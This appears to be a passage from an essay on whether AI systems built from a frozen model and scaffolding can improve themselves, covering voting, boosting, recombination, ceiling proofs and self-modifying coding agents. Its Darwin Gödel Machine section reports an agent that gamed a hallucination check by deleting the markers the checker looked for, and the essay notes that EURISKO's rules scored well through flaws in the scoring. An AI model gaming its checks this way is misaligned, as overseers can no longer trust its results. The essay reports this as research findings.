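In the table puzzles, a combination beat each of its parts because the parts had different strengths. A combination can also beat its parts when they are all equally good. Suppose three modules answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 70 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4 percent of the time. With eleven such modules, the majority is right about 92 percent of the time, although no module has improved.

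The gain depends on the modules failing on different questions. If all three fail on the same questions, the majority is right 70 percent of the time, no better than one module alone. Voting can also lower accuracy. If the modules always fail in pairs, never alone or all together, each can still be right on 70 percent of the questions, but two of the three will be wrong on 45 percent of them, so the majority will be right only 55 percent of the time. If no two modules ever fail on the same question, the majority is always right. A vote among three modules that each score 70 percent can therefore have any accuracy from 55 to 100 percent. Three copies of one language model are likely to share many of their errors. Researchers have measured how often AI agents fail on the same cases.

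In 1990 the computer scientist Robert Schapire proved that one can sometimes deliberately make the errors fall in different places. His proof concerns learners, which use labelled examples to produce a rule for classifying new cases. A weak learner's rules are only slightly better than guessing, perhaps right 51 percent of the time. A strong learner can reach any accuracy short of perfection, given enough examples and time. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant had asked whether every problem that a weak learner can handle also has a strong learner. There was reason to doubt it, because Kearns had already argued convincingly against the natural approach of running a weak learner many times and taking a majority vote.

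Suppose a learning algorithm sorts payments into genuine and fraudulent only slightly better than chance, whatever mix of examples it is trained on. *The Strength of Weak Learnability* (Schapire, 1990) showed that running such an algorithm repeatedly, changing the examples between runs, and combining the results can make the sorting highly accurate.

1. Train the learner on ordinary payments to get a first rule.
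2. Assemble a second set of payments, half of which the first rule gets right and half of which it gets wrong. The first rule is now no better than a coin toss. Train the learner on this set. Because the learner always beats guessing, the second rule must contain something that the first one missed.
3. Assemble a third set from payments on which the first two rules disagree, and train the learner on those to get a third rule.
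4. To classify a new payment, use the answer of the first two rules if they agree and the answer of the third if they don't.

If each rule is wrong on at most a fraction *a* of the kind of examples it trained on, the combination is wrong on at most 3*a*² − 2*a*³ of ordinary payments. For an error rate of 30 percent, this bound is 21.6 percent. A majority vote of three rules with independent errors would have the same error rate, but this bound holds even if the errors aren't independent.

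The next step is to treat the whole procedure as a single, better learner and repeat the same steps with it. A second round lowers the error bound from 21.6 to 12 percent, a third to 4 percent and a fourth to about 0.5 percent, with up to 81 basic rules in the final combination. Progress is much slower with a weaker initial learner. If it is right 51 percent of the time, the bound given by the same formula takes twelve rounds, and up to half a million basic rules, to fall below 1 percent.

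This result strongly supports the recombination reply, since it turns a mediocre component into an excellent system without using a better component. But the conditions are demanding. The learner has to beat guessing on every possible mixture of cases, including mixtures of only the hardest ones. This requirement matters, as Kearns and Valiant had shown, because some problems can be learned weakly but not strongly when the mixture of cases is fixed. The procedure also needs correctly labelled examples, so somebody must already know which payments were fraudulent. And it needs a learner that can learn afresh from each new set of examples. A frozen language model can do this only indirectly, if the scaffold puts different examples in its prompt each time and its answers change enough as a result.

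Schapire's theorem also implies that if no efficient method can learn to solve some class of problems with 99.9 percent accuracy, then any efficient method will fail to do even slightly better than guessing on some mixture of those problems. Boosting, as this technique is known, therefore cannot make a system learn to solve problems that are beyond it. It suits tasks such as fraud detection, where many past cases have known answers. It helps much less with inventing a better planner, because there is no collection of correct answers to learn from.

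### Invention as recombination

Voting and boosting are special cases, but most invention may work by joining familiar parts. The economist W. Brian Arthur (2009) argues in *Where Darwin doesn't fit* that new technologies are combinations of existing ones. Satellite navigation, for example, combines satellites, computer chips, radio transmitters and receivers, and atomic clocks. Each successful combination can then become a component of later ones. In *The Nature of Technology*, Arthur rejects vague appeals to genius and describes invention as solving a problem with existing pieces, then solving the problems that come up along the way. If he is right, a system of ordinary ability could do a good deal of inventing.

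Arthur allows for one other source of novelty, the discovery of new phenomena. Radar depended on the fact that metal objects reflect radio waves, which an engineer could not have discovered by rearranging radio parts. But using that fact still required existing transmitters, circuits and receivers.

Arthur and Polak (2004), in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, tested the idea in a simulation. They started with one of the simplest components in electronics, a NAND gate, which takes two inputs and outputs 0 only when both are 1. At each step, the program randomly wired together 2 to 12 existing circuits. It compared the result with a list of useful functions, such as comparing or adding numbers, and kept any circuit that came closer to one of them than earlier circuits had, or that did the same job with fewer components. The circuits it kept could then be used as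 components in later combinations.

Within 64,000 steps, the program built a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, using a list of goals suited to arithmetic. That circuit performs one of more than 10^177,554 possible functions with the same number of inputs and outputs, so blind search had practically no chance of finding it. The program succeeded because it could build on simpler useful circuits. When Arthur and Polak removed one intermediate goal, a circuit that adds two bits and a carried digit, the program did not find even a 2-bit adder in a million steps. It also did worse when they replaced the intermediate goals with arbitrary functions of the same size.

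In the experiment, one completely understood component was enough to build everything, and the search needed no intelligence. The result is still discouraging for unguided search, because people had chosen a list of goals that led from easy to hard, and the program could check every circuit perfectly. An AI system trying to improve its own judgement would have to find useful intermediate goals itself, and it might not be able to tell whether it had met them.

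Even a successful search can generate more combinations than people can examine. Martin Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, modelled the growth of knowledge on a research station that breeds new plants by crossing existing varieties. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on models of this kind, gives an example in which 100 ideas make 4,950 pairs. If 1 percent are useful, the stock grows by 49 ideas, which people can then combine too. The next round offers 6,076 new pairs and about 61 more useful ideas. For several rounds this looks like ordinary growth, but by the fifth there are about 1.6 million new pairs to examine, and by the sixth there are 153 million.

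If each pair cost a million dollars to investigate, an economy the size of the United States in 2020 could examine only 21 million a year, even if it spent its entire output on them. Once there are more possible pairs than the economy can examine, adding more makes no difference. Weitzman concludes that growth is ultimately limited less by generating new ideas than by processing potential ideas into usable form.

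An assembled system would face the same bottleneck. It could propose new arrangements of its modules with almost no effort, but testing each one would take time and money. An AI might ease the bottleneck by predicting which combinations are worth testing. *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2017) models how better prediction of this kind could speed up discovery. A language model trained on thousands of papers about software design could plausibly make some of these predictions, ruling out unpromising combinations before anyone tests them.

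According to the essay, Agrawal and colleagues doubted that AI could keep up indefinitely with the growing number of possible combinations. Just 266 ideas can be combined in about as many ways as there are atoms in the observable universe. This is less of an obstacle if the search splits into small problems, as it does with the clicking safe. If it doesn't split, extra intelligence will help for a while, until there are again too many combinations to search.

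People have been recombining tools for a very long time without producing runaway improvement. Vinding quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who observed in 2010 that Intel's percentage growth had slowed even though its faster chips help its engineers design the next generation of chips. This counts against treating an enormous number of combinations as a forecast of enormous gains, but it doesn't refute the recombination reply, which requires only that some better arrangement exists.

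### How much better could the best arrangement be?

Suppose the scores of the 1,860,480 chains on the fifty accounting problems follow a bell curve, with an average of 30 and a standard deviation of 2. The team has tried 1,000 chains at random. The chance that it has found the best one is about 1 in 1,860, so the sceptic would be wrong to say that the builders had exhausted the possibilities. But the best of the team's 1,000 chains would probably solve 36 or 37 problems, and the best of all the chains about 40, so the team already has most of the gain after trying a tiny fraction of the arrangements. Competent engineers, who do not choose at random, may have even less left to find.

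The gain from rearranging parts depends on how common exceptional arrangements are. Jones calculates how the best find improves with more trials under different distributions of quality. If quality follows an exponential distribution, in which outstanding results are rare, the best find grows only with the logarithm of the number of trials, so a million trials find something only about twice as good as a thousand do. If quality follows a Pareto distribution, in which a few results are far better than the rest, the best find can grow much faster. With a typical Pareto curve (an exponent of 2), going from a thousand trials to a million makes the best find about 32 times as good. Nobody has established which curve describes the designs of AI agents. Researchers have run automated searches over such designs, and their results are better evidence than counts of possible arrangements.

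The recombination reply is therefore a good answer to the claim that familiar parts leave nothing to discover. Unless the builders happened on the best arrangement, which is unlikely, the arrangement can be improved, though perhaps not by much. A near-human system might not find the improvement, however. It would have a good chance where tests are reliable and easy to run and it can judge the parts separately, but a poor one where a change helps only in combination with several others.

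The reply offers even less support for the claim that the system would become superhuman, because the number of arrangements is unrelated to human ability. The best arrangement of a set of parts may not be good enough, even if some critics are wrong that recombination can never produce a new concept. In the illustration, the best of the 1,860,480 chains solves 40 problems out of 50. If a good accountant solves 47, even a perfect search of those chains will leave the system behind.

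## Do fixed parts set a ceiling?

A system that has tried every chain of its existing modules can still write new tools and tests for itself. Suppose its engineers allow this but permanently freeze the language model. That model must then build and use everything the system adds, so it is natural to expect the model to limit how good the whole system can become.

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) turns this expectation into a short mathematical argument. It compares the model to a craftsman's hands and the scaffold to the workshop. Better tools extend what the craftsman can make, but rearranging the workshop doesn't change how skilful the hands are.

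### Why the gains must shrink

Let V be a quality score between 0 and 1, such as the share of a program's tests that pass, and suppose the system revises its work in rounds. It starts with a score of V(0), and round t raises the expected score by at least η(t), which is always positive. After T rounds the expected score is at least V(0) + η(1) + … + η(T). No score can exceed 1, so however many rounds there are,

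η(1) + η(2) + η(3) + … ≤ 1 − V(0).

An endless series of positive numbers can have a finite sum only if the numbers shrink towards zero. If the maximum score is 1, a system that starts at 0.6 can gain at most 0.4, so at most 40 rounds can each add 0.01 or more, and at most 400 can each add 0.001 or more.

This is correct, and Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe it as elementary. But the gains don't have to fall steadily. A system could gain 0.001 a round for fifty rounds and then 0.2 when it writes a useful tool. The limit also comes from the scale, not the system. A test with fifty questions has a top mark, and a student who gets it may still be learning. If the measure were the hardest problem the system can solve, there might be no top mark, and the proof would not apply.

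A system's reachable set contains all the changes or solutions it can produce with its present components and scaffold. If the best of these scores 0.8, a system that starts at 0.6 can gain at most 0.2. To go further, it has to enlarge the set, but that may not be enough, since each addition may be worth less than the one before.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest that a system can enlarge its reachable set without any change to the model. Their example is a coding agent held up by a test that fails at random. The agent writes a small program that isolates the fault, and saves the program. In later rounds, it can use the program to check repairs that it could not check before.

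They call this an assumption and add another, that no scaffold built by a model with weights W can score above some limit, V*(W). If so, the total gain is at most V*(W) − V(0), and the system can pass that ceiling only if somebody changes the weights or the architecture. On a scale from 0 to 1, some limit must exist, even if it is 1. The substantive claim is that the weights keep the system below a perfect score, which nobody has proved or measured. The team verified the algebra with Lean, a proof-checking program, but they point out that Lean cannot verify the assumptions.

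### Picking the best of several agents

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues prove that when several agents run on the same frozen model, picking the best of their answers reaches the best agent's ceiling but cannot exceed it. On any one task this is obvious, because one of the agents gave the chosen answer. The benefit of the extra agents is speed.

The result is weaker than it sounds, because the proof defines an agent's ceiling as its best score on any task. Suppose that, of fifty accounting problems, one agent can solve only the first thirty and another only the last twenty. Each gets a perfect score on at least one problem, so each has a ceiling of 1, and so does the pair. But the pair can solve all fifty, which neither agent can do alone, if something reliably picks the right answers. The theorem also covers only selecting among answers. When one component finds a table entry and another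 solves the puzzle written there, they may reach an answer that neither would have reached alone.

A majority vote can do better than its members if they fail on different tasks, but we would need to measure whether real agents fail on different tasks.

### Fifty-five programming tasks

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues gave a simple coding agent four rounds to fix each of 55 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real problems reported in public software projects. The agent used either Claude Sonnet or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. In later rounds, it received no information about its previous attempt, the attempt itself, or the attempt and a list of the tests that still failed. They ran every combination of model, feedback condition and task five times, for a total of 1,650 runs, and scored each attempt with the project's own tests.

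The gains shrank with each round, as expected from the theorem. With Haiku, the average improvement in a task's best score was 0.097 in the second round, 0.036 in the third and 0.033 in the fourth. With Sonnet, it was 0.156, 0.068 and 0.029. The choice of model mattered far more than the kind of feedback. Sonnet passed at least 60 percent of the tests on 85 to 89 percent of the tasks, and Haiku did so on 44 to 49 percent. The kind of feedback made no detectable difference, although the experiment was too small to rule one out.

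To study voting, the team treated the 2 × 3 × 5 = 30 combinations of model, feedback and repeat as 30 separate agents. On average, an agent failed 36 percent of the tasks. If their failures had been independent, at least half of the agents would have failed on only 7 or 8 percent of tasks. Instead, at least half failed on 23 of the 55 tasks, or 42 percent, and all 30 failed on some. This is about as unfavourable a test of voting as one could design, since the agents used just two models from one company with slightly different prompts. It shows that repeated runs of related models tend to fail on the same tasks. Agents built on models from different companies might have fewer failures in common, but the team did not test any.

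The shrinking gains are weaker evidence of a ceiling than they look. The average gain would fall even if the agent had no ceiling, because the average includes tasks it had already solved, which could only contribute zeros, and the unsolved tasks were the harder ones. The software also stopped each run as soon as the agent passed, so nobody knows what further rounds would have done. More fundamentally, the agent never rewrote its scaffold. It made repeated attempts with a fixed set of tools, so the experiment could not test whether new tools would have let it solve more tasks.

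The team also examined 401 sessions in which programmers at a software company worked with AI. In 70 percent of the sessions with more than one commit (a saved batch of changes), the amount of code changed fell from commit to commit. In a fitted model, each commit changed about 77 percent as much code as the one before. For 9,395 sessions from before the company's programmers used AI tools, the figure was 86 percent, a decline of similar shape. People make the big changes first and then polish, so this decline doesn't show that the programmers had reached the limit of their abilities, and the same pattern in AI sessions is no better evidence of a limit.

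Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose an experiment that could separate the explanations, but they did not run it. It would hold the model fixed and give the agent progressively richer scaffolds:

- no tools
- the ability to run tests
- the ability to search the code as well
- the ability to write new tools during a run and keep them for later rounds

Every agent would attempt the same tasks and complete every round, even after a success. The researchers would record the gain per round and the coverage, which is the share of tasks the agent solves in at least one of many attempts. If richer scaffolds enlarge the reachable set, coverage should level off at a higher value with each richer scaffold, and it could level off and then rise again within a run only if the agent writes its own tools. If coverage is the same with every scaffold, the hypothesis is wrong, at least for those scaffolds.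 Even clear confirmation would not show where the ultimate ceiling is, because there might always be a better scaffold that no one has tried.

### A part that can make new parts

The count of 1,860,480 chains was based on a fixed list of 20 modules. The list is no longer fixed once one component writes programs and another runs them. Any program the model can write may become a new tool, so the number of possible scaffolds is unlimited.

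Given enough time and memory, a code runner can perform any computation that a computer can. If a superhuman AI can run on a computer, the example system could in principle run it, and the model would only have to write its code. Language models usually choose their words partly at random and give every continuation at least a tiny probability, so even a poor model has some chance of producing any given program. In this sense, frozen weights rule out almost nothing, and a weak model has the same ceiling as a strong one.

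None of this helps in practice. With an alphabet of 64 characters, there are about 4 × 10^180 possible texts of 100 characters. A computer testing a trillion of them every second since the Big Bang would have tried about 4 × 10^29. A useful AI program is far longer than 100 characters, and the system would also need to recognise the right one.

Cao and Yang (2026) deal with this in *Beyond Fixed Representations* by including a search budget in their definitions. They treat a task as feasible only if the system can find a solution within the budget, even if a solution exists in the space of programs. Likewise, a real system's practical ceiling is the best it can find with the time and computing power available. The weights strongly affect that ceiling, because a good model produces useful programs far more often than chance would, but the scaffold and the budget affect it too.

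### What a system can gain by changing only itself

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, argues for a limit of another kind. Benthall was responding to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had warned that a machine might rapidly improve itself into a superintelligence. For Benthall, part of becoming more intelligent is becoming better at prediction, and Bayes' theorem shows what prediction depends on:

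P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D).

Here H is a hypothesis and D is the data. P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before we see the data, and P(H | D) is its probability afterwards.

Suppose the accounting system has to classify an unexplained payment that must be either a deposit or a currency conversion. Past experience suggests a 90 percent chance that it is a deposit. The amount is not a round number, which is true of 20 percent of deposits and 80 percent of conversions. The probability that it is a deposit is then (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8), or about 69 percent.

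Benthall lists four ways to improve such a prediction:

| What improves | What limits it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of the calculation | A perfect calculation |
| Speed of the calculation | The hardware |
| The prior | The agent has no intelligent way to change it without data |
| The data | No fixed limit, but the data come from outside |

If a faulty program had put the probability at 85 percent, the system could repair the program and get 69 percent. After that, rewriting its own code would not improve the estimate further. It would need data from the world, in this case the bank's records. Benthall concludes that self-modification alone stops producing improvements too soon to cause an intelligence explosion, and that a system would mainly need better data and faster hardware. He adds that the argument is not decisive.

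The example system has a search tool and access to its users' files, so it isn't confined to changing itself. More importantly, perfect calculation is a very distant limit. Exact Bayesian reasoning over a large number of hypotheses would take more computing power than anyone will ever have, and people fall far short of it too. In pure mathematics, a perfect reasoner who knew the axioms would know every theorem that follows from them without further data. So when a mathematician proves something new from familiar axioms, the gain falls under accuracy and speed in Benthall's table, the two factors with hard limits. Mathematicians have made such gains for more than two thousand years without coming near the limit.

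### Combining concepts and inventing them

Cao and Yang see a different obstacle, which they call the vocabulary gap. They argue that today's AI systems are powerful at searching and recombining within a vocabulary that people have supplied, but rarely decide for themselves that it needs a new concept. Their examples of concepts that changed what people could think about include negative numbers, entropy and the gene. They imagine a model that has never learned any mathematics and sees pictures of five apples, seven chairs and three people. They ask whether it would form the concept of number and use it again later, and say that no current system does this.

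They propose two tests for whether a new concept is worth having. It should shorten the solutions to a whole family of tasks by more than the concept itself costs to state, and it should bring some previously infeasible tasks within the search budget. Suppose the accounting system writes a 200-line program for matching payments to invoices. If 20 jobs used to need 50 lines of code each and now need 20, the total falls from 1,000 lines to 600, including the new program. If the system can also now finish a job on which it always ran out of time, the program passes both tests. (The saving has to be counted over jobs that were already feasible, because Cao and Yang treat the solution to an infeasible one as infinitely long.)

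This example also shows that the line between combining and inventing is not sharp. The matching program only recombines ordinary instructions, but it does what Cao and Yang ask of a new concept. Although every adder in Arthur and Polak's simulation consisted of NAND gates, the search reached the larger adders only because it had kept the smaller ones as units. Most mathematical definitions are similar. A long enough sentence in the old terms could express the same thing, but without the definitions nobody would find the proofs. The vocabulary gap is therefore better understood as a limit on what a system can find than on what its parts can express.

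Some programs already add to their own parts in a limited way. DreamCoder solves programming puzzles, turns fragments that recur in its solutions into library functions, and uses them to solve harder puzzles, but only within a formal language and on tasks that people have chosen. AM, a program Douglas Lenat wrote before EURISKO, is a reason for caution about larger claims. It searched for interesting mathematical concepts by changing small programs, and it seemed remarkably creative. Lenat later traced much of that apparent creativity to the programming language, in which random changes often corresponded to meaningful mathematics.

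Inventing a concept is only useful if the system keeps it, and Cao and Yang describe a verifier gap that can prevent this. In the milder form, success is clearly defined but slow or expensive to check, as when a drug needs years of trials. In the more serious form, the existing standard cannot measure the concept's value at all. Suppose all fifty accounting problems involve finding out why a set of accounts does not balance. If a system invented the idea of forecasting next year's cash, its score would not rise, and an improver that keeps only what raises the score would discard the idea.

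A system could judge a concept by a stand-in for its future value, such as how much it shortens existing descriptions, but a stand-in can be misleading. EURISKO could revise the rules it used to judge its own ideas, and some of its rules got high scores through flaws in the scoring. In July 2026, Cao and Yang judged that no AI system clearly met their highest standard, which requires a system to invent concepts across many fields and revise its own criteria for judging them. They describe their framework as mainly conceptual and call for controlled experiments.

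People face the verifier gap too. Nobody could have known in advance how useful the concept of entropy would be, and Cao and Yang suggest that science progresses despite this gap partly because many researchers follow their curiosity in different directions. An AI system could therefore surpass the best individual scientist without closing the verifier gap, since individual scientists haven't closed it either.

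### Evidence from mathematics in 2026

If AI systems could only recombine familiar concepts, they would probably fail on problems that need a new idea. Mathematics is a good test because experts have worked on its famous open problems for decades and can judge what is new in a solution.

One early success is consistent with the idea that AI can make discoveries by recombining existing knowledge. In May 2026, an OpenAI model found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) called the result innovative because the model brought in ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Those ideas were available to everyone, but nobody had combined them in this way in eighty years. Human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks.

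The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI released in October, is harder to describe like that. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof, Researchers Raced to Beat the Machines* (2026) explains that the conjecture is roughly that it can be extremely hard to satisfy many constraints at once, even if a poor approximation is acceptable. *The Mathocalypse* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quotes the first reactions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years. Moshkovitz said that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code here is a way of writing information with built-in redundancy, so that a few random checks can expose errors. Moshkovitz called the new one "alien craziness", and it is neither the "long code" nor the "short code" that specialists already knew.

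Aaronson also lists a faster way to multiply matrices, which uses a completely different approach from earlier record-setting methods, and a solution to a problem that he and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007. The answer to that problem was the opposite of what most experts expected.

A human team led by Dor Minzer, a leading expert on the conjecture, and including two doctoral students published a weaker result in September, after hearing rumours of OpenAI's proof. According to *7年心血恐被AI抢先* (2026), on the Chinese news site Huxiu, their proof also depends on a new error-correcting code. So the problem seems to have required a new construction, and Minzer's team found one, but the AI found one that proves more.

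The new code's definition uses existing mathematics, so in a broad sense the code is still a recombination. The same is true of the code that Minzer's team found. If recombination in this sense includes the best work of human experts, being limited to it does not keep a system below human level.

Cao and Yang's tests also require a concept to prove useful across a family of problems. It was too early to judge this in October, when Aaronson wrote that apparently almost nobody had understood any of the new proofs. Moshkovitz suspected that a proof with a more natural code might exist, but also expected mathematicians to learn a lot from this one.

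This result does not close the verifier gap. Subhash Khot posed the conjecture in 2002, other people had established that it was important, and Lean could check the proof, so the AI did not have to decide which question was worth asking or what would count as an answer. Its success is evidence that a system can construct new concepts when the goal is fixed and a reliable check is available, but not that a system can improve itself. We can also infer little from it about fields where answers are harder to check.

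### Above or below human level?

Even if a frozen model does set a ceiling, that ceiling could be below or above human level. The best accountant scores 0.94 on the accounting problems. If the ceiling is 0.8, the system will never catch up, but if it is 0.98, the system will overtake the accountant and then stop improving. The proof that gains must shrink applies in both cases, because it does not involve human ability. Similarly, Genewein and colleagues expect growth in AI research as a whole to slow eventually, as it does in other finite systems, but they consider the point at which this would happen unknown.

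Human culture has grown while human brains have stayed largely unchanged, which gives some reason to think that a fixed mind can have a high ceiling. But the comparison is too favorable to a frozen model, because each human brain learns throughout life, while a frozen model must rely on notes and tools.

The ceiling must also depend on which model the engineers freeze. In the programming experiment, the choice between Sonnet and Haiku mattered more than anything else the researchers varied, although they did not vary the tools. A near-human system already has a model good enough to match competent professionals, so it needs much less room to improve than a weak system would to reach superhuman levels.

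A model's ceiling on a task is at least as high as the best result anyone has obtained from it with any scaffold. A single superhuman result therefore shows that the ceiling for that task is above human level, but repeated failures can't show that it is below, since a better scaffold may remain untried. Assuming that its weights stayed fixed while it worked, the model that proved the Unique Games Conjecture had a ceiling on that problem above anything specialists had achieved in 24 years. But a high ceiling in mathematics is not enough to make a system superhuman, because the same model might have a much lower ceiling in managing a company or judging a legal dispute, where nothing like Lean would reject its mistakes.

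## What happened when AI agents rewrote their own tools and workflows?

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues never let their agent rewrite its tools, so their experiment doesn't show how much an agent could gain by doing so. Other researchers have built agents that edit their own prompts, tools and workflows without changing the underlying model. These agents are the closest thing to the hypothetical near-human AI that anyone has tested, though none is near-human across most intellectual tasks. Most of them write software, and they began as fairly poor programmers.

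### Early attempts

Programs that edit their own methods are older than language models. Lenat's AM, from the 1970s, relied on hand-written heuristics, or rules of thumb, about which ideas to try. It could not create new heuristics for the fields it moved into, so its successor, EURISKO, changed and tested the heuristics themselves.

*Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1983), by Lenat and John Seely Brown, explains why this was so hard. Lisp, the programming language that had made AM look so creative, suited mathematics much better than heuristics. Each heuristic took up a long stretch of code, and small changes to it rarely produced a useful new rule. Lenat and Brown's remedy was a new language that split each heuristic into dozens of labelled slots, so that a small change usually produced a meaningful variant. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes another weakness. EURISKO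 relied on its user to interpret its results and weed out bad heuristics, so a person did much of the evaluator's work.

Language models greatly reduce the problem that Lenat and Brown identified, because the changes these models propose to a program usually make sense, even in an ordinary programming language. In 2023 Eric Zelikman and colleagues took a first step with *Self-Taught Optimizer*, or STOP. They wrote a short program, the improver, which prompts a language model for several improved versions of another program and keeps the one with the highest score. Then they gave the improver its own code to improve. GPT-4 proposed well-known search methods such as genetic algorithms, and the new improvers did better on a small set of test problems. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the improvers got worse on average.

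In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024), by Shengran Hu, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune, a "meta agent" running on GPT-4 wrote new agents in code, tested them and used the results to write more, at a cost of a few hundred dollars a run. The best of these agents, running on GPT-3.5, beat hand-designed agents by 13.6 points out of 100 on a reading test and by 14.4 on a maths test. The meta agent itself never changed, so it didn't become a better designer except by having more past examples to look at as the run went on.

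### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machine" is a theoretical AI that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can prove this for changes to a practical agent. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead tested each change, an approach borrowed from evolution.

Their starting agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and had two tools. One ran commands, and the other displayed or overwrote files, but only a whole file at a time. The agent could rewrite any of its own Python code, including its prompts, tools and workflow. A run produced 80 new agents, each in the following way.

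1. The software chooses a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far.
2. Another model, OpenAI's o1, studies the parent's record of a task it failed and proposes one general improvement, written as a request to a programmer.
3. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a child.
4. The software tests the child on ten programming tasks. If the child can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest children attempt a further 140.
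5. Any child that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The choice of parent favours agents that score well and have few children. If α is an agent's score between 0 and 1, and n is the number of its working children, its chance of selection is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n).

An agent that scores 50 percent and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. With nine children, its weight falls to 0.05, about the same as that of a childless agent that scores 20 percent. Weak agents therefore always have some chance of producing children. This helped, since the best agent's ancestors include two versions that scored worse than their parents.

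The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from public Python projects, rose from 20 to 50 percent in a run that took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The score on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, rose from 14 to 38 percent with o3-mini attempting the tasks. Zhang and colleagues then tested the first and best agents on all of Polyglot, most of which the search had not used. These agents scored 14.2 and 30.7 percent, so the gain shrank from 24 points to 16.5. Some shrinkage is normal because picking the top scorer from dozens of agents partly selects for luck. The SWE-bench score has no such check, because its tasks include the ones that guided the search.

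None of the agent's changes would surprise an experienced engineer. It rewrote its editing tool to show selected lines and replace a single passage. It added a check that made it try again if an attempt changed nothing or only the test files. Later versions made several attempts at a task and used a model to pick the best.

To find out which parts of the method mattered, the team also ran cut-down versions of the system.

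| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The parent is always the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without an archive, one bad edit handicaps every later agent, and the system hardly improved. In another version, the original agent made every change, to test whether the agents had become better at improving agents. That version still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, so nearly two-thirds of the full system's 30-point gain did not require an agent that was better at making improvements.

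The other 11 points may reflect a real improvement in the system's ability to modify itself. About 51 percent of the full system's children could still edit code, compared with 33 percent when the original agent made every change. But the full run cost more than twice as much as the version without an archive or the one with a fixed improver, which cost about $10,000 each. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that an apparent gain in the ability to improve can come from extra computation, and giving every version 80 iterations does not rule this out.

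Agents can also exploit the tests. In a side experiment, the team asked the system to stop agents from making up results for tools they had never run. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the checking program looked for.

### Did the changes help other models?

Zhang and colleagues ran different models in the first and the best scaffolds, without any further search. If the best scaffold were tuned only to one model's quirks, it should not have helped the other models.

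| Benchmark and model | First scaffold | Best scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The team concluded that the improvements generalise across models, and the SWE-bench results support this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than its predecessor in the first scaffold but much better in the best one, so the first scaffold must have been limiting its performance.

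On Polyglot, by contrast, the new scaffold added only about one point for either Claude model. Keeping the first scaffold and replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have produced a score of 32 percent, slightly more than the entire search achieved. Changing the scaffold can therefore help much more or much less than changing the model, depending on which one is limiting performance.

Improvements also transferred unevenly between the benchmarks. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, nearly as high as the agent that evolved on Polyglot itself. The Polyglot agent scored only 24.5 percent on SWE-bench, compared with 20 percent for the starting agent.

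### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses an agent's own score to predict how good its descendants will be, but an agent with a lower score can have better descendants. Suppose one version of the accounting system solves 32 of its 50 problems and its children solve 30 and 31. Another version that solves only 28 is the better parent if its children solve 34 and 36.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wenyi Wang and colleagues described in 2025, estimates the potential of an agent's whole line of descent to decide where to search. Liu and colleagues point out that this estimate depends on the search itself, since a line that the system has barely explored has little record to judge. The method still beat earlier self-improving coding agents while using less computing time. Its best agent evolved with GPT-5-mini and, when run with the stronger GPT-5, matched the best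 officially checked human-designed agents on SWE-bench Lite.

### Letting the agent rewrite its improver

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the overlap between programming and self-modification, which Walsh's speech recogniser lacked. It follows a fixed, human-written procedure for deciding what to improve next. Chen and colleagues report the criticism that systems of this kind are "rigid precisely where they most need flexibility".

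In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put the part that does the task and the part that changes the code in one program, and let the system edit all of it. At first, the task part only passed each question to a frozen model once and returned its response. The code-changing part started with only a one-line instruction to modify any part of the code.

The system worked on two jobs at once: predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper, and writing reward functions for simulated robots. A reward function is a formula that scores how well a robot is doing while it learns to move. A run of 100 iterations used about 84 million tokens, or short pieces of text. These are the median scores on new tasks over five runs.

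| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Improver fixed | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Existing human design | 0.630 | 0.348 |

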